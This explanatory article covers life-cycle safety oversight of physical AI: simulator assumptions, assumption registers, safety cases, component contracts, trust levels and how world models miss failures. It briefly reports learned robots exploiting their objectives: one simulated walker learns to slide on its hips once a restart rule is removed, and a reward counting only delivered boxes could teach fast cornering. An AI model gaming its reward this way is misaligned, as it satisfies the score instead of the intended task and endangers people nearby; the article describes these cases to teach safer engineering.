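# Life-cycle oversight of physical AI: following a risk from the training simulation to the machine's action

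## What is life-cycle oversight of a machine that acts in the physical world?

Life-cycle oversight of physical AI is the attempt to follow each risk from where it starts, often an assumption inside a simulator, to the movement of a real machine, with evidence and a responsible person at every step. Suppose a developer trains a self-driving car in a simulator where tyres grip wet asphalt better than real tyres do. The car learns to take wet bends too fast for real roads. The developer tests it in the same simulator, where that speed is safe, and it passes. When the car takes a wet bend at that speed on a real road, it slides into the oncoming lane.

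The wet-road case is a hypothetical from *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief by Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The car's tyres and other parts are sound, its software runs as its programmers wrote it, and the developer tested before release. Someone who inspected only the finished car, or only the test score, would find nothing wrong. The error shows up when somebody compares the simulator with a real wet road.

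A physical AI system is a learned model together with the sensors, controllers and motors through which it acts in the world. Robotaxis are the most familiar kind, and most of the field evidence comes from automated vehicles. Robots are less advanced. About five million industrial robots are in use, according to *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026), but most deployed robots repeat a single task, such as spraying car bodies. The more versatile robots that run on AI are still unreliable. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 percent of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. Even so, shipments of humanoid robots are rising fast, from roughly 2,500 in 2024 to a projected 82,000 in 2026.

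### The parts and who supplies them

Several components lie between a camera image and a turning wheel, and they often come from different firms. The table divides them as Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* does. The last column gives typical arrangements, which vary by product.

| Part | What it does | Typical supplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World model | Predicts how an environment changes in response to actions | World-model provider, such as NVIDIA with Cosmos |
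| Reasoning model | Interprets the scene, predicts paths and plans steps | Robotics-model developer |
| Vision-language-action model | Turns images and instructions into robot movements | Robotics-model developer, such as Google with Gemini Robotics |
| Controller | Converts a planned movement into commands for the motors | Hardware manufacturer or integrator |
| Sensors | Measure the surroundings and the machine's own position | Hardware manufacturer; the integrator decides where they go |
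| Motors and other actuators | Produce the movement | Hardware manufacturer |
| Safety system | Slows, stops or overrides a movement, for example through an emergency stop | Hardware manufacturer and integrator |

The integrator is the organisation that combines the model, the hardware and the workplace into one working system. The operator, such as a warehouse company or a hospital, then runs it.

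*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the present wave of vision-language-action models to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a large language model trained on both text and images and taught to output robot actions directly.

People use the term "world model" for quite different tools. Zhang and colleagues sort them into renderers, which generate images of a scene, simulators, which model its geometry and physics, and planners, which choose actions. A renderer only has to produce convincing images, so a developer who uses one as a simulator may train a robot on scenes where water flows in ways real water doesn't. It also matters whether developers use the world model only for training or build it into the finished machine, where it predicts the outcomes of possible actions while the machine runs.

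Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* that one company typically controls a chatbot's model, servers and interface. A warehouse robot may involve five organisations, each holding evidence that the others need. Robotaxi companies tend to do more of the work in-house, which is one reason lessons from vehicles may not carry over to robots.

### The stages

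In training and simulation, the developer decides which conditions the model will meet and which physical details to leave out. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a simulated safety test for vision-language-action models, states that its simulator only approximates friction and contact, and that its simulated people lack the unpredictability of real ones. Such simplifications are normal, and the job at this stage is to record them as conditions on which later evidence depends.

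Next, the integrator mounts the model on a particular machine in a particular workplace, where the position of a camera, a delay in the wiring or the weight of the load can change the effect of the same model output. The developer and operator then set the operating limits, the stated conditions under which the system may work, such as certain roads in certain weather or a fenced part of a factory floor. While the machine runs, runtime safeguards check, limit or replace individual actions. After release, an updated model, a new gripper or a rearranged warehouse can invalidate earlier evidence, so someone has to decide which tests to repeat.

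Yang and colleagues divide the life cycle differently, into research, design, data, model and deployment stages. They also follow it through to decommissioning, because a retired model may remain accessible through an old connection left open.

An error can spread slowly, from one stage of the life cycle to the next. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase on the way. If the training data and the evaluation use the same incomplete definition of success, no test will count knocking over the vase as a failure. An error can also spread quickly, through the parts of a working machine. In another of their examples, a bump shifts the mount of a robot's camera, and the robot estimates that an obstacle is farther from its path than it really is. The planner then picks a route with too little clearance. As the robot turns, the obstacle leaves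 the camera's view, so no later image corrects the estimate.

These hypothetical robot examples show how an error could pass between stages, but not how often it does. They support the practical rule that evidence from one stage does not automatically hold at the next. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) gives the same warning about simulation, where most existing safety benchmarks for these models run.

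### Why physical action changes oversight

Much of AI oversight developed around text and images, where there is often time between an output and its effect, so a filter can catch a harmful sentence before it reaches the screen. But a machine's motor can apply a harmful force before anyone has reviewed it, and the force can't be undone. Yang and colleagues conclude that protection has to work inside the control loop, the rapid cycle in which the machine senses, computes and moves.

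In one worked example, a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre per second. Every extra tenth of a second that the robot needs to react, including the time its model takes to compute an answer, adds 26 centimetres to the distance it must keep. The same delay would go unnoticed in most chatbots. Speed also limits what a human supervisor can do. Stanford Law School notes that a person assigned to watch the machine offers little protection if stepping in is practically impossible.

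The effect of a command also depends on the state of the world when the machine carries it out. An instruction to move forward one metre is harmless in an empty corridor but dangerous if someone has stepped into it since the last camera image, and a reviewer who reads only the command cannot tell which is the case. The machine's condition matters too. Brakes wear and sensors drift out of calibration, often with no visible sign, so a safety finding that was true at release can become false without any change to the software.

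Overseeing physical AI is still part of AI governance. Yang and colleagues review 24 governance topics and judge that two (dataset security and software auditing) carry over from digital systems unchanged, 17 need reworking, and five, including physical safety and hardware auditing, have no digital counterpart. Others might classify the topics differently, but by this count most of the work is adapting existing rules.

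### The origin in safety engineering

Engineers had the life-cycle idea long before machines ran on learned models. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882A* (1977) emphasized finding hazards early and then eliminating or controlling them. A later edition, the department's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), covers a system's whole life from design to disposal and requires managers to track every hazard, the measures against it and the risk that remains. Designers must first try to remove a hazard by design, then use safety devices, then warnings, and finally procedures and training. The next edition, 882E, explicitly covers artificial intelligence and autonomous systems, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*.

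The basic terms come from the same tradition. A hazard is a condition that can cause injury, death or damage. Risk combines how severe the resulting accident would be with how likely it is. On the wet road, the hazard is a car going too fast for its tyres to grip, and the risk depends on how often that happens and whether anyone is coming the other way.

Figures from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), support the advice to start early. HSE studied 34 incidents involving control system failures, and its *Out of control* (2003) keeps the analysis from the 1995 first edition. A trade report, *60% of control system accidents `are waiting to happen`*, gives the breakdown. Inadequate specification was the primary cause in 44 percent of the incidents, changes after commissioning in 20 percent, design and implementation in 15 percent, operation and maintenance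 in 15 percent, and installation and commissioning in 6 percent. Roughly six in ten of the failures were therefore in place before the system started work. The sample is small and predates learned robot control by decades, so the shares don't show where today's robots will fail. But they make it hard to defend inspecting only the finished machine on the day of release.

The safety case also comes from safety engineering. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Britain began requiring safety cases in its offshore industry after the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, which killed 167 people. The first of the inquiry's 106 recommendations was that regulation should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date*).

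The evidence in a safety case comes partly from verification, which checks a system against its written requirements, and partly from validation, which checks whether it works as its users need it to in the place where they will use it. NASA describes verification as checking whether "the product was done right" and validation as checking whether "the right product was done". If the engineers of the car in the rain had taken its permitted speed from the simulator and the car kept to it, the car could pass verification but would fail validation, because real tyres lose their grip sooner than simulated ones.

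### Two statements of the idea from 2026

The HAI brief applies this last distinction to the simulator itself. Zhang and colleagues start from two things that AI policy already tries to govern: the content a system generates and its authority to act, meaning which actions it may take and under whose supervision. They add the validity of the learned environment, meaning whether a simulated world matches the real one closely enough for its intended use.

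The wet-road car would satisfy rules about content and authority. The simulated rain may look perfect, and the car had permission to drive on that road. The fault is in the simulation where the car was trained, so every other vehicle trained there acquires the same fault, and every certificate based on tests there is wrong in the same way.

Engineers have always had to validate their simulators, but errors in a world model are likely to be harder to find and easier to copy. Specialists write the rules of a conventional simulator by hand, so a colleague can inspect the rule for wet tyres. A world model learns its behaviour from recordings, and producing a new environment with it takes much less labour.

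Zhang and colleagues also hold that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. They would base safeguards on how people use a system rather than on the type of model, because renderers, simulators and planners are merging. This is a policy argument and is not backed by an experiment. HAI has received money from Nvidia and Google, and one co-author, Fei-Fei Li, heads World Labs, a company that makes world models. HAI states that no outside entity sets its research agenda, but these ties are still relevant to the brief's claim that a rigid set of regulations would be premature.

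The AI Life Cycle Core Principles (AILCCP) are an attempt to turn such ideas into something an auditor or engineer can use. They were developed by Eran Kahana, a practising lawyer and research fellow (Stanford Law School, *Eran Kahana*), who also teaches a course on them (LearnFormula, *Understanding and Leveraging the AI Life Cycle Core Principles*). They began as a list of 37 principles in Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles* (2023). Kahana compiled many of them from bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO and added several himself, including Fidelity and Metrics. By Stanford Law School's *Turning AI Governance Into Operational Infrastructure* (2026), he had linked the list to 48 controls, 43 published standards, 18 risks and ten life-cycle phases. Each phase has default owners and a list of the evidence they should produce. A user can follow the links in either direction, such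 as from a risk to the standards that address it.

After the HAI brief appeared, Kahana added its third object to five of the principles, as he explains in Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*. Under Fidelity, the learned environment must now be validated for its intended use. Under Safety, a system that learned in simulation must be validated in the real world before deployment. Accountability now requires a time-stamped record of what the system perceived, inferred and did.

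The AILCCP are still one author's proposal, not a law or a tested method. In Stanford Law School's *From List to Restatement-Like Framework* (2026), Kahana describes them as an ongoing research project that he updates by hand. He says physical AI still needs a mapping of the controls and evidence required at each layer of a system, which would differ between a warehouse arm, a surgical robot and a car. Without that mapping, a developer who follows the principles knows that the simulator needs validation, but not which measurements of wet-road grip would be enough.

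## How is an assumption recorded so that it can be followed from stage to stage?

The developer of the wet-road car assumed that simulated asphalt grips like real asphalt, but never wrote that down. If the assumption had been recorded and assigned to someone, that person could have measured the grip of a real wet road and compared it with the simulated value. An assumption register is a list in which each entry gives a condition that safety evidence depends on, the person responsible for it, the check that would show it to be false, and what must happen if it is false.

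The idea of building a safety programme around such a list comes from *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015) by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. She adapted it from a planning method that the research organisation RAND developed mainly for the US Army. She argues that every design depends on assumptions about how the machine, its users and its surroundings will behave. Some are wrong from the start, and others become wrong later, when a part wears, staff take shortcuts or the workplace changes.

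### From a hazard to an entry

Take an invented warehouse robot that carries boxes at 2 metres per second. A laser scanner watches the floor up to 1.0 metre ahead, an area called the protective field, and the robot brakes when a person enters it. The register grows out of six steps:

1. The developer and the integrator analyse the hazards. One is that the robot brakes too late and hits somebody.
2. They turn the hazard into a claim: the robot stops before it reaches anyone who enters the protective field.
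3. They work out what has to be true for the claim to hold. The wheels need enough grip and the brakes have to respond soon enough. The simulator used a friction coefficient of 0.6 and a delay of 0.1 seconds, so both numbers go into the register.
4. They attach the evidence, such as simulated and real braking tests, and note the conditions of each test.
5. They choose a check that works while the robot is in use. For grip, the robot could measure how much its wheels slip whenever it brakes.
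6. They name an owner for each entry and decide in advance what the owner must do if the check fails, such as lowering the speed and repeating the braking tests.

Hazard analysis traditionally looks for parts that break, but this robot can skid into someone even when every part works. Most of the usual tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on ideas about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete, according to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. The analyst takes each command, such as "brake", and looks for situations in which it could come too late, not come at all, or do harm.

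The analysis also identifies assumptions about people. TCAS, the collision-warning system on airliners, gives no advice about a conflict if a pilot switches it on during that conflict. Its designers therefore assume that pilots switch it on before take-off, and auditors can check whether they do.

Leveson would record any assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, regardless of its estimated probability, because such estimates have a poor record. For example, the rate of dangerous events in the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries was assumed to be one in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. The drawback is a long list of assumptions, which she would rank by how severe the resulting accident could be.

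A check is useful only if somebody acts on the result in time. Xinyu Yang, Tianxing Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, propose that engineers specify five things for every condition they monitor: the assumption; the signal and how often it updates; the threshold; the response and its deadline; and who has authority to resolve the problem.

The chemical plant at Bhopal, where a gas leak in 1984 caused one of the worst industrial accidents in history, shows why the last two matter. When staff turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, somebody also raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm, so it could no longer give an early warning. An audit two years before the accident had found many safety devices inoperable or inadequate, and the company did not make sure they were fixed. Leveson proposes deciding how to respond before an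 assumption fails, because people under pressure find reasons to ignore a warning. She also suggests considering assigning the monitoring to people outside the project.

### How the entries fit into a safety case

A safety case shows why each entry in the register matters. Its basic parts are a claim, an argument for why the claim is true, and evidence. Koopman (2021), a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, gives a simple example. The claim is that a vehicle avoids pedestrians, and the argument is that it detects them and manoeuvres to avoid them. The argument breaks down into three smaller claims: the vehicle detects pedestrians, it steers around those it has detected, and it stops if it can't steer around them. Each needs its own evidence.

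Assumptions connect the evidence to the claim. A braking test on a dry floor supports the claim about the warehouse robot only if the warehouse floor is dry too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* sets out how different kinds of evidence tend to bring different assumptions. A mathematical proof holds for the model of the machine that the engineers analysed, and a statistical estimate applies to the kind of situation they sampled. A physical test covers only the scenarios they tried. Field records cover what the machine happened to encounter and what people reported.

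Writing the argument out also lets a reviewer judge whether the list of assumptions is complete. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) contrasts this with following a safety standard, where the reasons for thinking the list is complete stay implicit. This is a problem when the standard rests on an outdated assumption, for example that safety functions are simple and behave in much the same way in every situation.

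### Contracts between components

The warehouse robot's scanner, computer and brakes may come from three firms, none of which can vouch for the whole machine. An assume-guarantee contract splits the claim about the machine into claims about its parts. It states the assumptions made about a component's inputs and surroundings, and what the component guarantees as long as those assumptions hold.

The scanner's maker might guarantee that the scanner reports a person in the protective field within 0.05 seconds, assuming a clean lens. The brake maker might guarantee a certain deceleration, assuming a dry floor. The integrator then matches each assumption to another component's guarantee or to an entry in the register. No component can guarantee a dry floor, so the register entry for that assumption goes to the operator.

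In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend such contracts for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. They want the contract to cover the meaning of the data as well as its format, including units, coordinate systems, how long a reading stays valid and how uncertain it is. Otherwise a planner may treat as fact a perception model's guess that an object is a pedestrian. They also point out that a contract only records what a component is supposed to do, so somebody still has to show by test or proof that the component does it. Contracts can also reduce the work of updating a machine, because the integrator may not have to verify the whole machine again if a new component is shown to meet the old contract.

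Several contracts can form a chain in which each contract's guarantee serves as the next one's assumption. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a care robot that has to visit three rooms and bring water where needed. A user layer checks the plan against the instructions and the rules before the robot has looked at the building. An operational layer then compares the plan with current conditions. It blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way and allows the robot through a dim corridor only below a set speed. A functional layer controls the robot's movement.

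If the three layers' guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all three hold together with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2, however their failures are related. If each holds in 99 percent of runs, all three hold in at least 97 percent. That still allows up to three failures in every 100 runs, far too many for a robot that works among patients. Engineers can get the exact probability by multiplying the layers' reliabilities, but only if they measured each one in runs where the earlier layers had worked. Bensalem and colleagues sketch a design, and they list estimating these probabilities from real operating records as an unsolved problem.

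### A worked example

The warehouse robot's stopping distance is v × t + v² / (2μg), where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The first term is the distance the robot covers before braking, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. The claim requires the total to stay below 1.0 metre.

*Illustrative example with invented figures*

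| Stage | Speed, delay, friction | Stopping distance | Record that should catch the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | 2 m/s, 0.1 s, 0.6 | 0.54 m | Register: the developer enters the delay and friction that the simulator used |
| Integration | 2 m/s, 0.25 s, 0.6 | 0.84 m | Contract: the integrator measures the real delay, finds that it breaks the assumption of 0.1 s and recalculates |
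| Wet floor | 2 m/s, 0.25 s, 0.3 | 1.18 m (too long) | Friction entry: the operator's check fails and the agreed response is a lower speed |
| Wet floor with speed cap | 1.7 m/s, 0.25 s, 0.3 | 0.92 m | Operating limits: the cap applies whenever the floor is wet |
| Later update | 2.5 m/s, 0.25 s, 0.6 | 1.16 m (too long, even when dry) | Change-control record: a new speed triggers a new calculation before release |

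The integration row is the easiest to get wrong. The longer delay means the robot needs more grip, but an integrator could miss this because the robot still stops inside its protective field. With the simulator's delay of 0.1 seconds, the robot would stop in time on any floor with friction above about 0.26, which includes the wet floor. With the real delay, it needs about 0.41. An integrator who updates the delay entry but not the friction entry leaves the operator with a limit that is no longer safe.

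The update can go wrong in a similar way. Engineers who take the delay from the original simulation will calculate that a robot moving at 2.5 m/s stops in 0.78 metres, and they will approve the new speed. They will get the correct answer of 1.16 metres only if they have received the integrator's measurement.

The highest safe speed on the wet floor is just under 1.8 m/s, so a cap of 1.7 m/s leaves a margin of 8 centimetres. The cap also adds an assumption that the robot or its operator detects when the floor is wet.

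Real teams often work from different assumptions without knowing it. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers tend to build testing, formal verification and runtime monitoring separately, with inconsistent assumptions. It recommends standard documents that state a system's operating assumptions and known limits. Checking whether the simulator's friction value was realistic is a separate problem that belongs to simulator testing.

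### Tracing in both directions

Tracing forwards means starting from an assumption and finding every claim, limit and movement that depends on it. When the integrator changes the delay from 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, the links lead to the stopping distance, the friction limit and the permitted speed. Tracing backwards starts from something that happened. If the robot bumps into a worker, the investigator goes from the movement to the claim it disproved, and then to the evidence and assumptions behind that claim. Either one of these was false or the register lacked an entry. The data in the robot's event recorder can then help show which.

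The links can be simple. In the robot case study in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), every requirement has two labels, one identifying the software requirement it came from and one identifying the claim that the resulting evidence will support. One requirement, for example, limits the probability that the robot's battery runs out away from a charging point. If the evidence for this requirement later proves wrong, an engineer can see at once which claim has lost its support.

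Larger systems need software to keep the links up to date. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes a valet-parking system whose engineers used a tool to generate evidence automatically and maintain the claims. This shows that such record-keeping is feasible on an industrial product.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows what can happen when a correction to an assumption doesn't reach the people who rely on it. The design assumed that two O-rings, or rubber seals, would fail independently, so that one could back up the other. Tests had disproved this many years before the fatal flight, Leveson writes, but nobody entered the change in the database at the NASA centre where officials made the launch decision.

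Engineers also trace backwards from measurements, so that they can find a false assumption before it causes an accident. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds as written. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires SPIs. For the warehouse robot, an SPI could be the distance left between the robot and the person after each emergency stop. A distance of less than 10 centimetres would put the stopping claim in doubt, even if the robot had hurt nobody.

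Tying each measurement to a claim matters more than collecting many measurements. NASA's shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before it lost Columbia, and according to Leveson none of them helped to predict the loss. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) connects each indicator to the risk assessment behind the safety case, using the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself. Engineers can then update the estimated risk with field measurements and check whether the indicators and the safety case still agree.

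### Grading the evidence and keeping it current

A register shows which assumptions hold, but a buyer or regulator may want to know how trustworthy the machine is overall. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, which researchers from Xspark AI and four universities published in July 2026, offers a scale for this. It first divides the work into four layers. The model layer proposes actions, and the system layer carries them out within physical limits. The evidence layer establishes which claims about the machine are justified. The deployment layer keeps those claims valid during use through monitoring, human intervention and control of changes.

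The scale then runs from T0 to T5.

| Level | What the evidence supports |
| --- | --- |
| T0 | No claim: the machine may have given impressive demonstrations, but nobody has shown that it can be trusted in use |
| T1 | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour within physical limits, under continuous human supervision |
| T2 | Selected skills with runtime monitoring, where a person still has to step in promptly |
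| T3 | A complete task under validated conditions, where the machine recognises when it must slow down, recover or ask for help |
| T4 | Several tasks in a validated setting, where the machine handles defined, foreseeable failures without immediate human help |
| T5 | A claim that stays justified as models, tasks and sites change, because a managed process keeps renewing the evidence |

A level applies to one machine doing one job in one setting, so the same robot can be at T3 in one warehouse and T1 in another. The T3 example is a warehouse robot that picks and places specified objects in validated workspaces. Assessors look at capability, safety, hardware and software reliability, evidence, and governance. The level cannot be higher than the weakest safety-critical area allows, so a very capable model with poor monitoring stays near the bottom.

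The level can also fall, for example when evidence expires, monitoring is lost, an incident remains unresolved, or the machine or its surroundings change. The invented robot could lose its level when its operator raises the speed to 2.5 m/s, and regain it only with new evidence. This makes the scale useful alongside the register. But the scale sets no numerical thresholds and is not a certification scheme, so two assessors could place the same robot at different levels until each industry agrees on its own figures.

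Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues propose a more continuous version, in which every system has an "assurance state" that people can maintain, inspect and re-establish throughout its life. This state would connect each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence is valid. Information from the field could then strengthen, weaken or overturn a claim. When a component changes, engineers would renew only the evidence that depends on it. For the warehouse robot at 2 m/s after integration, the state might be that the stopping claim holds on dry floors and is suspended on wet ones.

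The same proposal includes a shared specification that would let an engineer follow a rule from the text of a regulation to its tests and the runtime check that enforces it. All this is a research agenda, though working examples cover parts of it. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that spans design, operation and later updates, but its demonstration on a nuclear inspection robot implements only the design phase.

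### Confirmation bias and unnoticed assumptions

People who set out to show that a machine is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. This confirmation bias is the most serious objection to safety cases. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of it.

The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. The accident review, which *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes, found that it was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* adds that the review blamed the use of safety cases for a "culture of paper safety".

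Leveson, whose work is the basis for the assumption register, is probably the most prominent critic of safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some of the criticisms, such as the claim that engineers always wait until the end of development to write a safety case, but they accept that confirmation bias is a real risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that the same concern applies to AI companies that write safety cases for their own systems, since they may aim to demonstrate safety rather than assess it.

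The usual reply is to make somebody responsible for challenging the safety case, preferably somebody who doesn't depend on its success. Safety engineers call a specific reason to doubt an argument a defeater. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes two kinds that have symbols in Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety cases as diagrams. A rebutting defeater is a counter-argument with its own support, such as a test in which the warehouse robot took 1.18 metres to stop. An undercutting defeater adds a fact that weakens the argument, such as that all the braking tests took place on a dry floor.

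Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for such objections in *Defeater Cards*. They reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 things a good record should contain. These include who raised the objection and their expertise, which version and component it concerns, what risk remains after the fix, and what event should reopen the question. Reviewers should also keep rejected objections, because the reason for rejecting one may later prove false.

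*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports that engineers use recorded challenges to counter confirmation bias on real systems. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that an unsystematic search for defeaters can suffer from the same bias and become superficial. Gohar and colleagues tried their cards on two case studies and left user studies for later. Independent challenge is still worth having, but nobody has shown how much bias it removes.

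The other objection is that nobody can list an assumption they haven't noticed, and the warehouse example contains one. Its formula gives only the distance that the robot covers, so comparing the result with the protective field assumes that the person in front of the robot stands still. Even with the simulator's delay and a dry floor, the robot needs 0.44 seconds to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.70 metres in that time. Together they close 1.24 metres, which is more than the protective field allows. The claim was therefore false from the first row of the table, even if every record in the last column was complete and correct.

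A structured search finds some of these gaps. At a drinking-water treatment plant, researchers used an extension of STPA to look for warning signs and compared them with those the staff already used. Leveson reports that they found 43, of which 37 were new, and that the plant considered 14 important enough to add to its safety management system. This is good evidence that a method can find warning signs that experienced staff overlook. But the study covers only one plant, and the count of warning signs does not show how many assumptions the researchers also missed.

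Field indicators help with what the search misses because they can test a claim directly. The gap left between the robot and a person after an emergency stop would shrink to nothing when people walked towards the robot, even if no one had considered that people might be walking. But the warning comes only once people are near the machine, and a quiet warehouse may produce very few emergency stops. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* cautions that an absence of recorded harm can reflect limited use, careful operators or luck. It would be safer to collect the warehouse robot's first measurements with a moving dummy than with staff.

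## How do the assumptions of a simulation end up in the machine?

The warehouse robot's register lists a friction coefficient of 0.6, but an engineer who searches the robot's software may not find that number. If the robot learned to drive in the simulator, it learned to brake at whatever distance worked on a floor with that much grip, so the assumption is now part of how it moves.

### How a machine learns in a simulator

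Developers train a policy, which is a learned rule that turns sensor readings into actions. A common method is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error:

1. The simulator sets up a starting situation, such as a robot facing a shelf.
2. The policy picks an action.
3. The simulator calculates what the action does and produces the next sensor readings.
4. A reward function scores the result, for example with one point for each box that reaches the conveyor.
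5. Over many attempts, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring actions become more likely.

Training on real robots is much slower than training in simulation. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, reports that Google needed 17 months and 13 robots to collect about 130,000 demonstrations for RT-1, the predecessor of RT-2. Another team trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes by running thousands of simulated robots at once, and the policy then worked on the real robot.

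The policy learns the effects of its actions only from step 3, and what counts as success only from step 4. The table gives invented examples of what can go wrong.

| Assumption about | Simplification in the simulator | Possible effect on the real machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friction and contact | Every surface has the same grip | A gripper holds a glossy box too loosely |
| Sensor noise | Camera images are sharp and evenly lit | The robot loses track of a box in glare |
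| Delay | Commands take effect at once | The arm overshoots its target |
| Objects | Boxes are rigid and evenly filled | A half-empty sack shifts and falls |
| People | Workers walk in straight lines | The robot passes too close to someone who turns back |
| Scenarios | Aisles are always clear | The robot has never practised avoiding a fallen pallet |
| Reward | Only delivered boxes count | The robot takes corners as fast as it can |

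Contact is especially hard to simulate because its forces change very quickly and depend on tiny surface details, which the standard files describing a robot leave out (He and Xu).

Some assumptions look like mere technical settings. Simulations of walking robots usually restart when the robot's torso drops below a certain height, which saves computing time. In one case from *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), researchers removed this rule. The simulated robot immediately fell over and learned to slide along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. The restart rule had been keeping it upright, though few people would think to list such a rule in an assumption register.

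### Hand-built simulators and learned world models

Errors in a hand-built physics simulator come from oversimplified equations, wrong values and bugs, and an engineer can look for each of these. A world model learns from recordings instead, so it tends to make errors in situations the recordings don't cover.

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations and often contain no recordings of failure. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects 12 configurations of world models. They altered successful actions so that the task should fail, for example by loosening the grip or releasing an object early, and checked whether the model's generated video showed the failure. Kling 3.0 Omni showed every normal task completed, but it showed the failure in only 36 percent of the altered cases. More training on successful robot data raised DreamDojo-2B's completion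 score on normal tasks from 14 to 92 percent, but the share of failures it showed correctly fell from 49 to 23 percent. Other AI models graded the videos and agreed with human experts more than 85 percent of the time.

One weakness of this test is that nobody carried out the changed actions to confirm that they fail. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, did carry them out, in a conventional simulator, and collected 484 confirmed failures. A world model trained further on the usual data rated about 80 percent of these failures as likely successes. When the researchers added confirmed failures and successes to the training data, that share fell to 30 to 43 percent across four training runs. In the run with the lowest figure, the model wrongly rated 38 percent of successful actions as failures, up from 31 percent. On one set of longer tasks, it still couldn't tell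 success from failure better than chance. In a small test of the method with a different world model and a physical arm, the prediction looked like a success for 33 percent of the 30 failed attempts, down from 90 percent.

Zhang and colleagues call it the "visual plausibility trap" when people trust a simulated world because it looks real. Some errors are easy to see, such as the objects that shifted or vanished after a few minutes in Google's world model Genie 3 when it was released in 2025. A viewer is less likely to notice the error in a smooth video of a robot lifting a box that it should have dropped. A policy trained on such videos could learn that a loose grip is good enough.

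### How small errors add up

A simulator can be almost right at every step and still be badly wrong about a long task. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, puts a limit on how wrong. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out its conditions:

- The simulator and the real world have the same possible states and actions, and the same fixed policy runs in both.
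- Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the simulator gets that reward wrong by at most ε.
- In every state, the simulator misplaces at most a fraction p of the probability of what happens next.

For a task of H steps, let V be the expected total reward in reality and V̂ the expected total in the simulator. Then

|V − V̂| ≤ εH + pH(H − 1)/2

Errors in the reward grow in proportion to the length of the task, while errors in the physics grow with roughly the square of the length, because one wrong step can make every later step wrong. In a task of H steps, a mistake at the first step puts H − 1 later rewards at risk, a mistake at the second puts H − 2 at risk, and so on, for a total of H(H − 1)/2.

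This formula is too pessimistic for long tasks because it counts some losses more than once. After the simulated robot has gone one way and the real one another, the rest of the task is already lost. Lobel and Parr show that a share of at least (1 − p)ᵗ of the probability still matches after t steps. If the simulator gets the rewards exactly right, this gives a lower limit:

|V − V̂| ≤ H − (1 − (1 − p)ᴴ)/p

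The next table applies both formulas to a robot that makes ten decisions a second in a simulator with p = 0.001.

*Illustrative calculation; errors are shares of the highest possible score*

| Length of task | Steps | Largest error, original formula | Largest error, Lobel and Parr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 100 | 5% | 4.8% |
| 100 seconds | 1,000 | 50% | 37% |
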